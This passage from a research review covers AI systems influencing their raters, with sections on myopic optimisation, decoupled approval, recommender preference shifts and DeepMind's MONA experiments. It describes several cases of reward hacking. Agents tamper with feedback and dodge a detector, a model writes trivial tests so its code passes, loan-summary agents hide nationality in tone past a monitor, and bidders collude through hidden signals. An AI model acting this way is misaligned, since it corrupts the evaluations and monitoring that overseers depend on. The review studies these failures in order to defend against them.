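In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Bob's reward for each step depends on which Bob is judging:

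| Who judges | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI acts three times. If it always leaves Bob alone, he doesn't change, and his satisfaction totals 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, the total is −300 by his original judgement and 300 by his later judgement. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at the time, the total is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. An AI that maximises this last total will show Bob the conspiracy theories and change his judgement, because 100 is more than 30.

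Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the later Diana. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

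The paper compares eight rules using these two stories and three others. In the first, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In the second, clickbait pleases users at first but makes them lose trust in later recommendations. In the third, an AI can make Charlie drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration.

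| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Result in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
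| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Takes the default action in all five stories |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Converts Bob if the designer chooses the wrong version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Takes the default action in four of the five stories |

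Carroll and colleagues consider path-specific objectives most similar to the natural shifts reward. Derek would still long to be a poet if the AI did nothing, so under the natural shifts reward the AI judges its actions by that longing and pushes him into a life he hates. This is the same kind of side effect as the engaging report, with a worse result. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them.

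Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their verdicts on the stories support the first claim, since six of the rules lead to at least one action they mark as undesirable. The evidence that the other two, the constrained rule and ParetoUD, are too cautious is weaker. Both nearly always lead to inaction, but Carroll and colleagues never mark that inaction as undesirable. They argue instead that such caution would be excessive in systems such as tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change. They acknowledge that readers may dispute their verdicts. They also designed the stories to show that each failure is possible, so the stories give little indication of how often it would occur.

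The difficulty is less serious for some ratings than for others. When raters judge whether a program works, few people would object if the developer decided that the judgement of an alert, unflattered rater should count, making it a privileged reward. The choice is much harder when people rate a companion or adviser they have talked to for months. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

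### Short-term training and long-term plans

The arguments so far concern agents that pursue their training objective, but a trained model may have learned to pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues' proof, for example, applies to an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective.

One reason is that the objective removes the reward for influencing raters but doesn't penalize it. Suppose the agent can add flattery to the plain report without lowering its quality. The path-specific objective gives both versions a 6, so if the model learned a habit of flattery from human text before this training began, the objective doesn't discourage it. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model even helps preserve the habit.

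Another way to change the objective is myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward. A shorter horizon can remove an incentive to influence. If the AI acts only twice, converting Bob earns $-100 + 100 = 0$ and leaving him alone earns 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two possible reward functions, where influence can't be undone. They prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence if the average reward available after influence is higher than the best available without it. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Clickbait scores well when only the next click counts, because the loss of trust takes longer to appear.

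An agent trained only on immediate results would also be poor at tasks that need planning. *MONA* addresses this by rewarding each action with approval, which Filan (2025) describes as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good. This training may not make the agent itself short-sighted, since Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks only about the short term.

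Suppose flattery takes a week to work. A flattering first report has quality 4, but it makes the rater 5 points more lenient towards a plain report the following week.

| First report | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Flattering | 4 | 11 | 15 |

Ordinary training favours flattery because it credits the first report with the total rating, while myopic training on the first rating favours the plain report. Now suppose approval comes from a model that forecasts total ratings. It gives the plain report 12 and the flattering one 15, so the agent learns to flatter even though training credits each action only with its immediate approval. In general, if the approval $A(s,a)$ equals the expected total reward $Q(s,a)$, myopic and ordinary training have the same best action. To predict such approval well, an agent must also work out the long-term consequences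 of its actions.

The answer is that approval should forecast how useful an action will be, rather than how high future ratings will be. A person who judges the flattering report in advance has no reason to credit it for making them lenient later, so they would give it a 4. The agent might still be able to think of the plan, but training wouldn't reward it. This protection depends on the approver's judgement as well as the short horizon, and it fails if the approver can't tell what an action is for.

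A model might also act for the long term even if it cares only about its present reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a button that gives the agent 1 point now but takes away 10 at the next step. An agent that cares only about the current step should press it. But the agent might reason that its earlier self faced the same choice and thought in the same way. If they choose alike, not pressing the button leaves the agent 9 points better off. Similarly, a model might behave well throughout training for a small chance of release, if it values release highly enough. This argument doesn't show that any existing model reasons this way.

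If developers could inspect how a model makes decisions, they could check for such reasoning directly. Hubinger and Shimi hope that a precise definition of myopia would help an overseer do this. LCDT gives one definition, but it describes how a finished agent decides, not how to train one. To use it as a test, the overseer would have to identify which parts of the model's picture of the world represent agents. A model that was myopic in some other way would fail the test.

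## Experiments in simulated worlds

The proofs describe agents that pursue their objectives perfectly, so researchers have also trained imperfect agents in small simulated worlds to see what they learn. A simulation lets a researcher look up facts that nobody can observe in people, such as how a rater would have judged an action without interference. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used small neural networks, with programs standing in for people.

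### Judging one action while taking another

An agent usually receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback also earns the inflated score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, broke that link. In decoupled approval, each training step works as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
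2. It carries out one of them.
3. The rater judges how good the *other* one would be in the same situation, taking its long-term effects into account.
4. The learning algorithm uses that judgement to make the judged action more or less likely.

Suppose the agent delivers one report and the rater judges a proposal for another. The rater's honest forecasts are 6 for the plain report and 4 for the flattering one. Delivering the flattering report makes the rater lenient, so they add 5 to their score for whatever they judge next.

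| Report being judged | Agent delivers plain | Agent delivers flattering | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

With ordinary approval, the rater judges the delivered report, so the only possible scores are 6 for a plain report and 9 for a flattering one, and the agent learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, leniency raises both averages by 2.5, so the plain report still averages two points more than the flattering one.

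To see why this works in general, write $k$ for the judged action, $\delta(s,k)$ for its honest approval in situation $s$, and $c$ for the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out. The average update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)].$$

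$\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to make $k$ more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the term containing $c$ disappears. That term can be split off only if the agent draws the two actions independently and tampering shifts every judgement by the same amount. The distortion cancels only on average, so a single update can still reward flattery, for example when the agent has just flattered the rater, who then gives flattery a 9.

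Farquhar and colleagues later classed decoupled approval as a path-specific objective whose default action is a second sample from the agent's own policy.

### Decoupled approval against a tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment in a 3D environment that *REALab* (2020) describes. Feedback reaches the agent through a pair of blocks. The distance between them encodes the score, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes its own feedback. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

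A neural network served as the rater. It had learned the task in a version with secure rewards, and it did not specifically penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

They tested both kinds of approval with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They also tried correcting the reward. They trained a detector on episodes labelled as tampering or honest, then subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering. The episode ended if that estimate passed 0.5.

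| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with detector penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for reference | 6% | 14.8 |

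The detector looked excellent before training began. On a standard agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode that involved tampering. But the agent trained against it learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each one slightly, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. The penalty left the incentive in place, and training found a way around the penalty. (The gap between 78% and 84% means little, since results for standard agents varied by about 20 points between runs.)

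In this environment, changing the objective worked but correcting the reward didn't. The correction relied on a single detector trained beforehand, and a developer who kept retraining it on new tricks might do better. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector to an agent that had little to gain from tampering because its rewards were secure, accidental tampering fell from 6% to 2%. They recommend combining detection with a method that removes the incentive to tamper.

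Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing the long-term reward used in standard training with immediate approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%, depending on the algorithm. Decoupling then brought it down to 12% or 6%. Agents trained on approval without decoupling threw blocks that they came across on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Myopic optimisation had removed the incentive to create opportunities to tamper, but agents still had a reason to use any they came across. *MONA* later tested this distinction in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox.

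The approval agents also had the advantage of a rater that already knew how to do the task. In a second task, where agents collect good objects and avoid bad ones, the researchers trained the rater to avoid tampering. Every approval agent then tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, while the standard agent tampered in 68%. Decoupling may be unnecessary when the rater recognises tampering, so it is most useful when the rater can't.

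Each result averages only two training runs. *REALab* also reports that agents never discovered tampering if the blocks were too far from the apples, so the environment had to be adjusted. The percentages therefore depend on the layout and are weak evidence of how often agents would tamper in other environments.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds in which tampering shifted all judgements equally, as the proof assumes. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the rater's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

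### When the judged text sways the judge

The blocks in this environment are separate from the action the rater judges. But with language models, the action is usually a text that the rater has to read. Suppose raters read only the report they are judging and never see the one the agent delivers. The plain report then gets 6 and the flattering one gets 9, as in ordinary training. The distortion now comes from the judged action, so it no longer cancels out.

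The rater could instead judge a neutral description of the report, but if the agent wrote the description, it could flatter the rater there.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related failure from what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback that the same action later receives. Suppose delivering flattery adds 5 to the rater's later judgements of flattering reports and nothing to judgements of plain ones. If the agent delivers flattery with probability $p$, the flattering report averages $4 + 5p$ and the plain one stays at 6. Training then discourages flattery when $p$ is below 0.4 and encourages it when $p$ is above 0.4. This fits the researchers' unproven suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at the start. A model that has already learned to flatter from human text might start with $p$ above the threshold.

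Decoupling also makes the rater's job harder, because the rater has to imagine the results of an action the agent doesn't take. The experiments avoided this problem by using a trained network.

### How the learning algorithm can restore an incentive

Even when tampering shifts all judgements equally, decoupled approval can fail because of a detail in the learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues built a world with two actions, one that deserves an approval of 1 and another that deserves 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. Decoupled Q-learning reliably preferred the better action in only 15 of 100 runs without a correction to its updates.

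The cause was a correlation that built up during training. When the policy favoured tampering, the action the agent took and the action the rater judged were both likely to be tampering. The rater therefore tended to judge tampering just when the feedback was inflated. Giving more weight to judgements of actions the agent seldom proposes removed the correlation, and the number of successful runs rose to 98.

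Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a broader version of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift can exist but be hidden, meaning the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it however long it trained. Myopic optimisation should hide the incentive, because the benefit of the shift comes only at later steps.

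One experiment uses a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by a full point, much like working to win a rater's goodwill. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but an agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect.

Simple myopic learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection step favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Developers who keep whichever model users like best apply the same kind of selection.

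Cooperation also emerged without selection. Q-learning with no population and no credit for future rewards learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, though the researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation appeared in its records alongside the high rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. A simple average was enough for the agent to learn cooperation, without reasoning that its past and present choices go together, as the agent did in the button example above.

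As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that works to win a rater's goodwill then leaves the friendlier rater to the next learner, so it gains no advantage in the selection step. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of simple learners in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step.

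### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learns to predict what each user will click, and its predictions determine which article appears at the top. Seeing that article makes the user more interested in its type, and users who like what they see visit more often. The recommender can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by making those tastes more predictable, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

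Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it changed users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders pick up the incentive. Because they built the shifts in interests into the simulation, the experiment shows that selection can amplify such shifts, but not that real news feeds produce them.

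Context swapping failed here. Once the audiences in the copies of the environment had diverged, a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping slowed learning when used without population-based training and made no significant difference to the shifts when used with it.

In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation 100 times with a path-specific objective. They treated users' interests as the delicate state and users' loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately earn. They then changed the score that decides which recommenders the training method copies. The new score counts the clicks that the recommendations would have received if users' interests had followed a default course. The researchers tried all three of their methods for estimating the default:

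| Default | Users' interests when calculating the score |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | Stay as they were at the start |
| Policy baseline | Develop as they would under random recommendations |
| State baseline | Shift slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step |

All three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy fell very little, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty still changed about as much as before, which the researchers intended. Context swapping ended with more drift, although it looked better at first because it slowed learning.

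This experiment is the most direct test of a path-specific objective described so far, and it supports the claim that removing an incentive changes what a trained system does. But users' interests still drifted, and some drift occurred even under a completely random policy. In this simulation, people grow fonder of whatever they see, which makes their interests, the delicate state, unstable. A recommender that correctly picks a user's favourite topic therefore also strengthens that preference.

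The objective was also easy to calculate in the simulation, because the researchers had a table of every user's interests and knew the equation that changed it, whereas a company has only users' clicks. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they had no standard for what users' preferences ought to become.

### Predicting and penalising changes in preferences

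In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate users' preferences from their clicks. They trained a network on 7,500 simulated histories, each recording ten rounds of what a recommender showed and what the user chose. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and an assumed rule converts these into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the estimates to make the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

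To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose the next set of items. They then sample the user's choice from the network, add both to the history and repeat. This simulates a future for each user before anyone deploys the recommender.

They then compared the predicted preferences with two reference points that they considered fairly safe, namely the user's initial preferences and those the user would develop under random recommendations. If $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value of the item chosen at time $t$ according to preferences $u$, the recommender maximises the sum over time of

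$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\right],$$

where $u_t$ is the user's actual preferences, $u_0$ the initial ones and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ those under random recommendations. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight. A recommender that turns a cyclist into a gambler and then serves betting tips does well on $u_t$ and badly on the other two.

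The simulated users started with similar preferences, but some preferences made people's choices more predictable and so easier to serve. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly everyone towards one of these. The table gives total scores by each standard:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
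| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the long-term recommender ended up with content that had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree. The rise in the sum is also less impressive because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

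These figures come from training and scoring with the true model of the users, which no company would have. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still did far better when scored with the true model, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the manipulative one. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17, so it was nearly right about the penalised recommender but gave the manipulative one more than twice its true score. It still ranked the two correctly, but a developer who used it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to release would have underestimated the harm.

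The penalty also differs from a path-specific objective. It keeps the term for current preferences, so the recommender can still gain by changing them, and the other two terms have to outweigh that gain. Those terms depend on what users actually choose, so the recommender has a reason to keep people's preferences near the reference points. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system built only to match initial preferences would try to stop people from changing at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* later gave cases where using either reference point alone leads to a bad result.

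The simulated users and the rule for their choices were assumptions, and the researchers designed the simulated world so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through those people's beliefs about the world, and say that modeling these changes could take much more data.

### Simulations from 2026

Recent work has made learned models of users more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a model that predicts how people will respond to an item given their history. The researchers changed five-star ratings in users' histories to one star and found that predicted engagement shifted accordingly. They also ran the model through ten-round interactions with different recommenders. They describe the model as a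 useful stand-in for rewards but "not an oracle" for human behaviour.

A developer could use such a model to help estimate what a user would have preferred under a default policy, or equally to train a recommender to exploit how people's preferences respond to what they see.

Two other simulations concern tampering with a reward the agent generates internally, with no rater involved. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all 20 agents solved a task that involves finding a key and opening a door. When the researchers added a free reset action that gave a shortcut to the internal reward, only 4 of 20 solved it. On average, the agents with the reset action also did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, though the two groups used different random seeds.

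*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave 80 agents an action that tampers with their reward, and all 80 learned to use it. Only one agent in one group of 20 still solved the task, and none did in another, while all 20 agents in each comparison group without the action succeeded. The researchers calculated that an optimal agent in a world of this kind would tamper once or twice and still reach the goal within 13 steps. The incentive to tamper therefore doesn't by itself explain why so many trained agents failed.

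## Experiments that shortened the planning horizon of language models

Uesato and colleagues had reduced tampering by training small simulated agents on immediate approval. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a similar change on language models. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), combines immediate reward with a rater's forecast of how useful each action will be.

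The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that requires combining at least two steps. For example, an agent might first win over a reviewer and then submit careless work. The researchers wanted to prevent such strategies even when nobody can detect them.

### The two objectives

At step $i$, the agent is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. The two kinds of training adjust that action to maximise different quantities:

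| Training | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$ |
| MONA | $r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$ |

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a number, at most 1, that discounts later rewards. MONA splits the reward into an immediate part, $r^I$, and the rater's approval, $r^A$. It drops the sum over later steps, so the objective accounts for later effects only through approval.

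MONA and ordinary training can share nearly all their code. In both, the developer lets the model work through a whole task and collects a rating for each step. For MONA, the developer then splits the record into single steps and runs the usual update on each one as if it were a complete episode. Rating every step, known as process supervision, doesn't shorten the planning horizon by itself, because ordinary training adds up the ratings and credits early steps with the rewards they make possible later.

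In the main experiments, both methods received identical feedback, as one of the researchers stressed in the comments under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. The methods differed only in whether training passed rewards back to earlier steps, so the comparisons isolate the effect of the objective.

The theorem in *MONA* depends on which paths remain in the causal graph. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the action $a_i$ through each later state to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. Under MONA, the only paths run through the immediate state to the immediate reward and to the approval. The agent therefore has no control incentive over later states or rewards, but it can still gain by deceiving the rater about its current action.

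### Writing the tests that judge the code

The first experiment let a model influence its own assessment. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The set-up represents a developer who can't fully check the work and relies on the model for part of the evaluation.

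Suppose the agent can write either ten copies of one easy test or ten varied tests, all of them correct. The experiment gave test-writing a tenth of the weight of coding. If the program passes every easy test but only 70% of the varied ones, the rewards before the length penalty are:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to test-writing, ordinary | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
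|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they raise the reward for the program. MONA gives both sets the same credit.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method and checked the agents' programs against separate, high-quality tests. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on tests the agents had written themselves, but lower on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on programs that returned a constant.

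The ordinary agent's tests had started to narrow before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers artificially left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They report that without this instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack and MONA still didn't, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

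In the table, easy tests earn as much as varied ones, so Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA agents wrote varied ones. Lindner thought that the rater had probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He added that the model had little tendency to write trivial tests at the start, and that MONA gave it no incentive to begin. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

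Both methods used the same rater, so its preference for thorough tests can't explain why only ordinary training led to the hack. But the quality of the MONA agents' tests may well have depended on that preference. With a rater that scored both sets of tests equally, the result would depend on the model's existing habits.

### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The second experiment tested whether an agent would pass itself information it was supposed to leave out. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and summarised it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary. Another copy of the model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one.

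The researchers built the data so that nationality was the best predictor. They first labeled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. As a result, cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality always did. A decision that matched the label earned 1 and one that didn't earned −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

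In five runs of each method, the MONA agents came close to 0.4 and the ordinary agents exceeded it. The monitor gave both kinds of agent a negligible penalty at most. To check that the ordinary agents were using nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but barely changed the MONA agents' scores.

The ordinary agents had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of their summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary credited her with a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English, although the figures were the same. Someone who read only one of these summaries would have had no reason to suspect that its tone depended on her nationality.

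A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the agents to hide nationality. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty, and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still left it out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long-horizon training can produce a hidden signal that a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agents to hide it.

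The team also gave the agents' summaries to a frozen copy of the original model, which no longer learned, and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the frozen model did about as well with the ordinary agents' summaries as those agents did themselves, so the tone alone was enough to sway a reader with no special training. Later, the agents did much better than the frozen model because they had learned to write and read a signal that it partly missed.

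### When outcomes re-enter the approval

In the loan experiment, MONA worked because the reward for the summary didn't depend on the decision that followed. The researchers then broke this condition on purpose by having a frozen model decide on the loan from each summary and using the reward for its decision as approval for the summary. This resembles decoupled approval in that the agent being trained doesn't carry out the rest of the task.

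The hack returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through tone and the frozen model responded to that tone without being trained to. Changing the applicants' nationality again changed the decisions. Training was as short-sighted as before, but the approval now carried information about the outcome to the first step.

The theorem gave no protection because its proof assumes that approval depends only on the immediate state. Using the frozen model's decision adds a path to the causal graph from the summary through that decision to the approval, so the agent may again have a control incentive over what happens later. Developers could add such a path without noticing, since scoring a step by trying out what follows looks like a sensible way to automate approval. Hindsight feedback, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge, carries the same risk.

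*MONA* lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The rater predicts whether the action would help if the rater did the rest of the task | Rules out plans that the rater couldn't carry out |
| The rater predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the rater can't see |
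| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting the hack |
| The rater finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the rater into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator comes back |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

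The researchers expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They left measurements of how safety and performance change along the list for later work. Their example for the third option is a loan market in which traders notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The rater would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed.

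According to Filan, such failures generally occur when a rater foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but not how the agent will get it. A rater who can't foresee the reward gives the action no extra credit, and one who sees that the reward will come from a hack refuses to approve. Suppose an agent proposes a new company structure, and the rater can tell that it will be profitable but not that the profits will come from misconduct. The rater approves, and short-sighted training teaches the agent to set up the misconduct.

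Lindner thought this combination of knowledge would be rare in a person who simply thinks a plan through, but agreed that it could arise with a prediction market. He had no general method for preventing approval from depending on outcomes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out deriving approval by working backwards from outcomes. Approval derived this way could reward flattery, just as the forecasts of total ratings could in the earlier example of two weekly reports.

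### Longer horizons and a learned approver

A third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which an agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 point per block and loses 0.01 points per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one of the blocks, it can push both into the hole and earn a point for each. The researchers calculated approval from how well a policy that pushes in only one block would do from each position, then added random noise to imitate a fallible rater.

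This world is small enough that the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step, the agent never learned to block the camera, and with longer horizons it did so more often. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When the researchers changed the world so that blocking the camera took more blocks, longer horizons became safe. A developer couldn't rely on a longer horizon being safe without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes.

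A longer planning horizon does not always bring more reward. The researchers built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also concede that a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step earns approval for some other reason.

Another test started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This shows that the method can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as keep agents from discovering one. But moves towards the hole earned higher approval than moves towards the camera, so training favoured replacing the old behaviour.

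Developers don't have a perfect policy from which to calculate approval, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried learning the approval instead. It first examined the data released with the original work. In those data, agents given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval never hacked and succeeded in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published difference but don't come from a new training run.

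For the learned version, Heath fitted two simple classifiers to recorded episodes. One estimated the chance of intended behaviour from the agent's situation and action, and the other estimated the chance of hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and that most settings were run only once. The result therefore can't show whether a learned approver would remain safe once the agent became competent. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

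Heath's follow-up covers only the gridworld, so it doesn't test whether the language-model results hold for other models or tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a tighter constraint on training suppressed hacking more but could also hold back learning. It leaves training over several turns to future work, and suggests that hacking may be worse in that setting because a model can build up an exploit through intermediate actions.

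In one of the DeepMind team's experiments, MONA made no difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents given ordinary training tried various forms of collusion, including signals hidden in their bids, but then returned to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to difficulties in the learning set-up and left the auctions out of their main results. The three main environments therefore show what MONA can do when ordinary training finds a hack, but they don't measure how often that happens.

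### What a short horizon gives up

A MONA agent can only learn long-term plans whose steps look useful to a rater in advance. This rules out plans that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would have struggled to learn the move.

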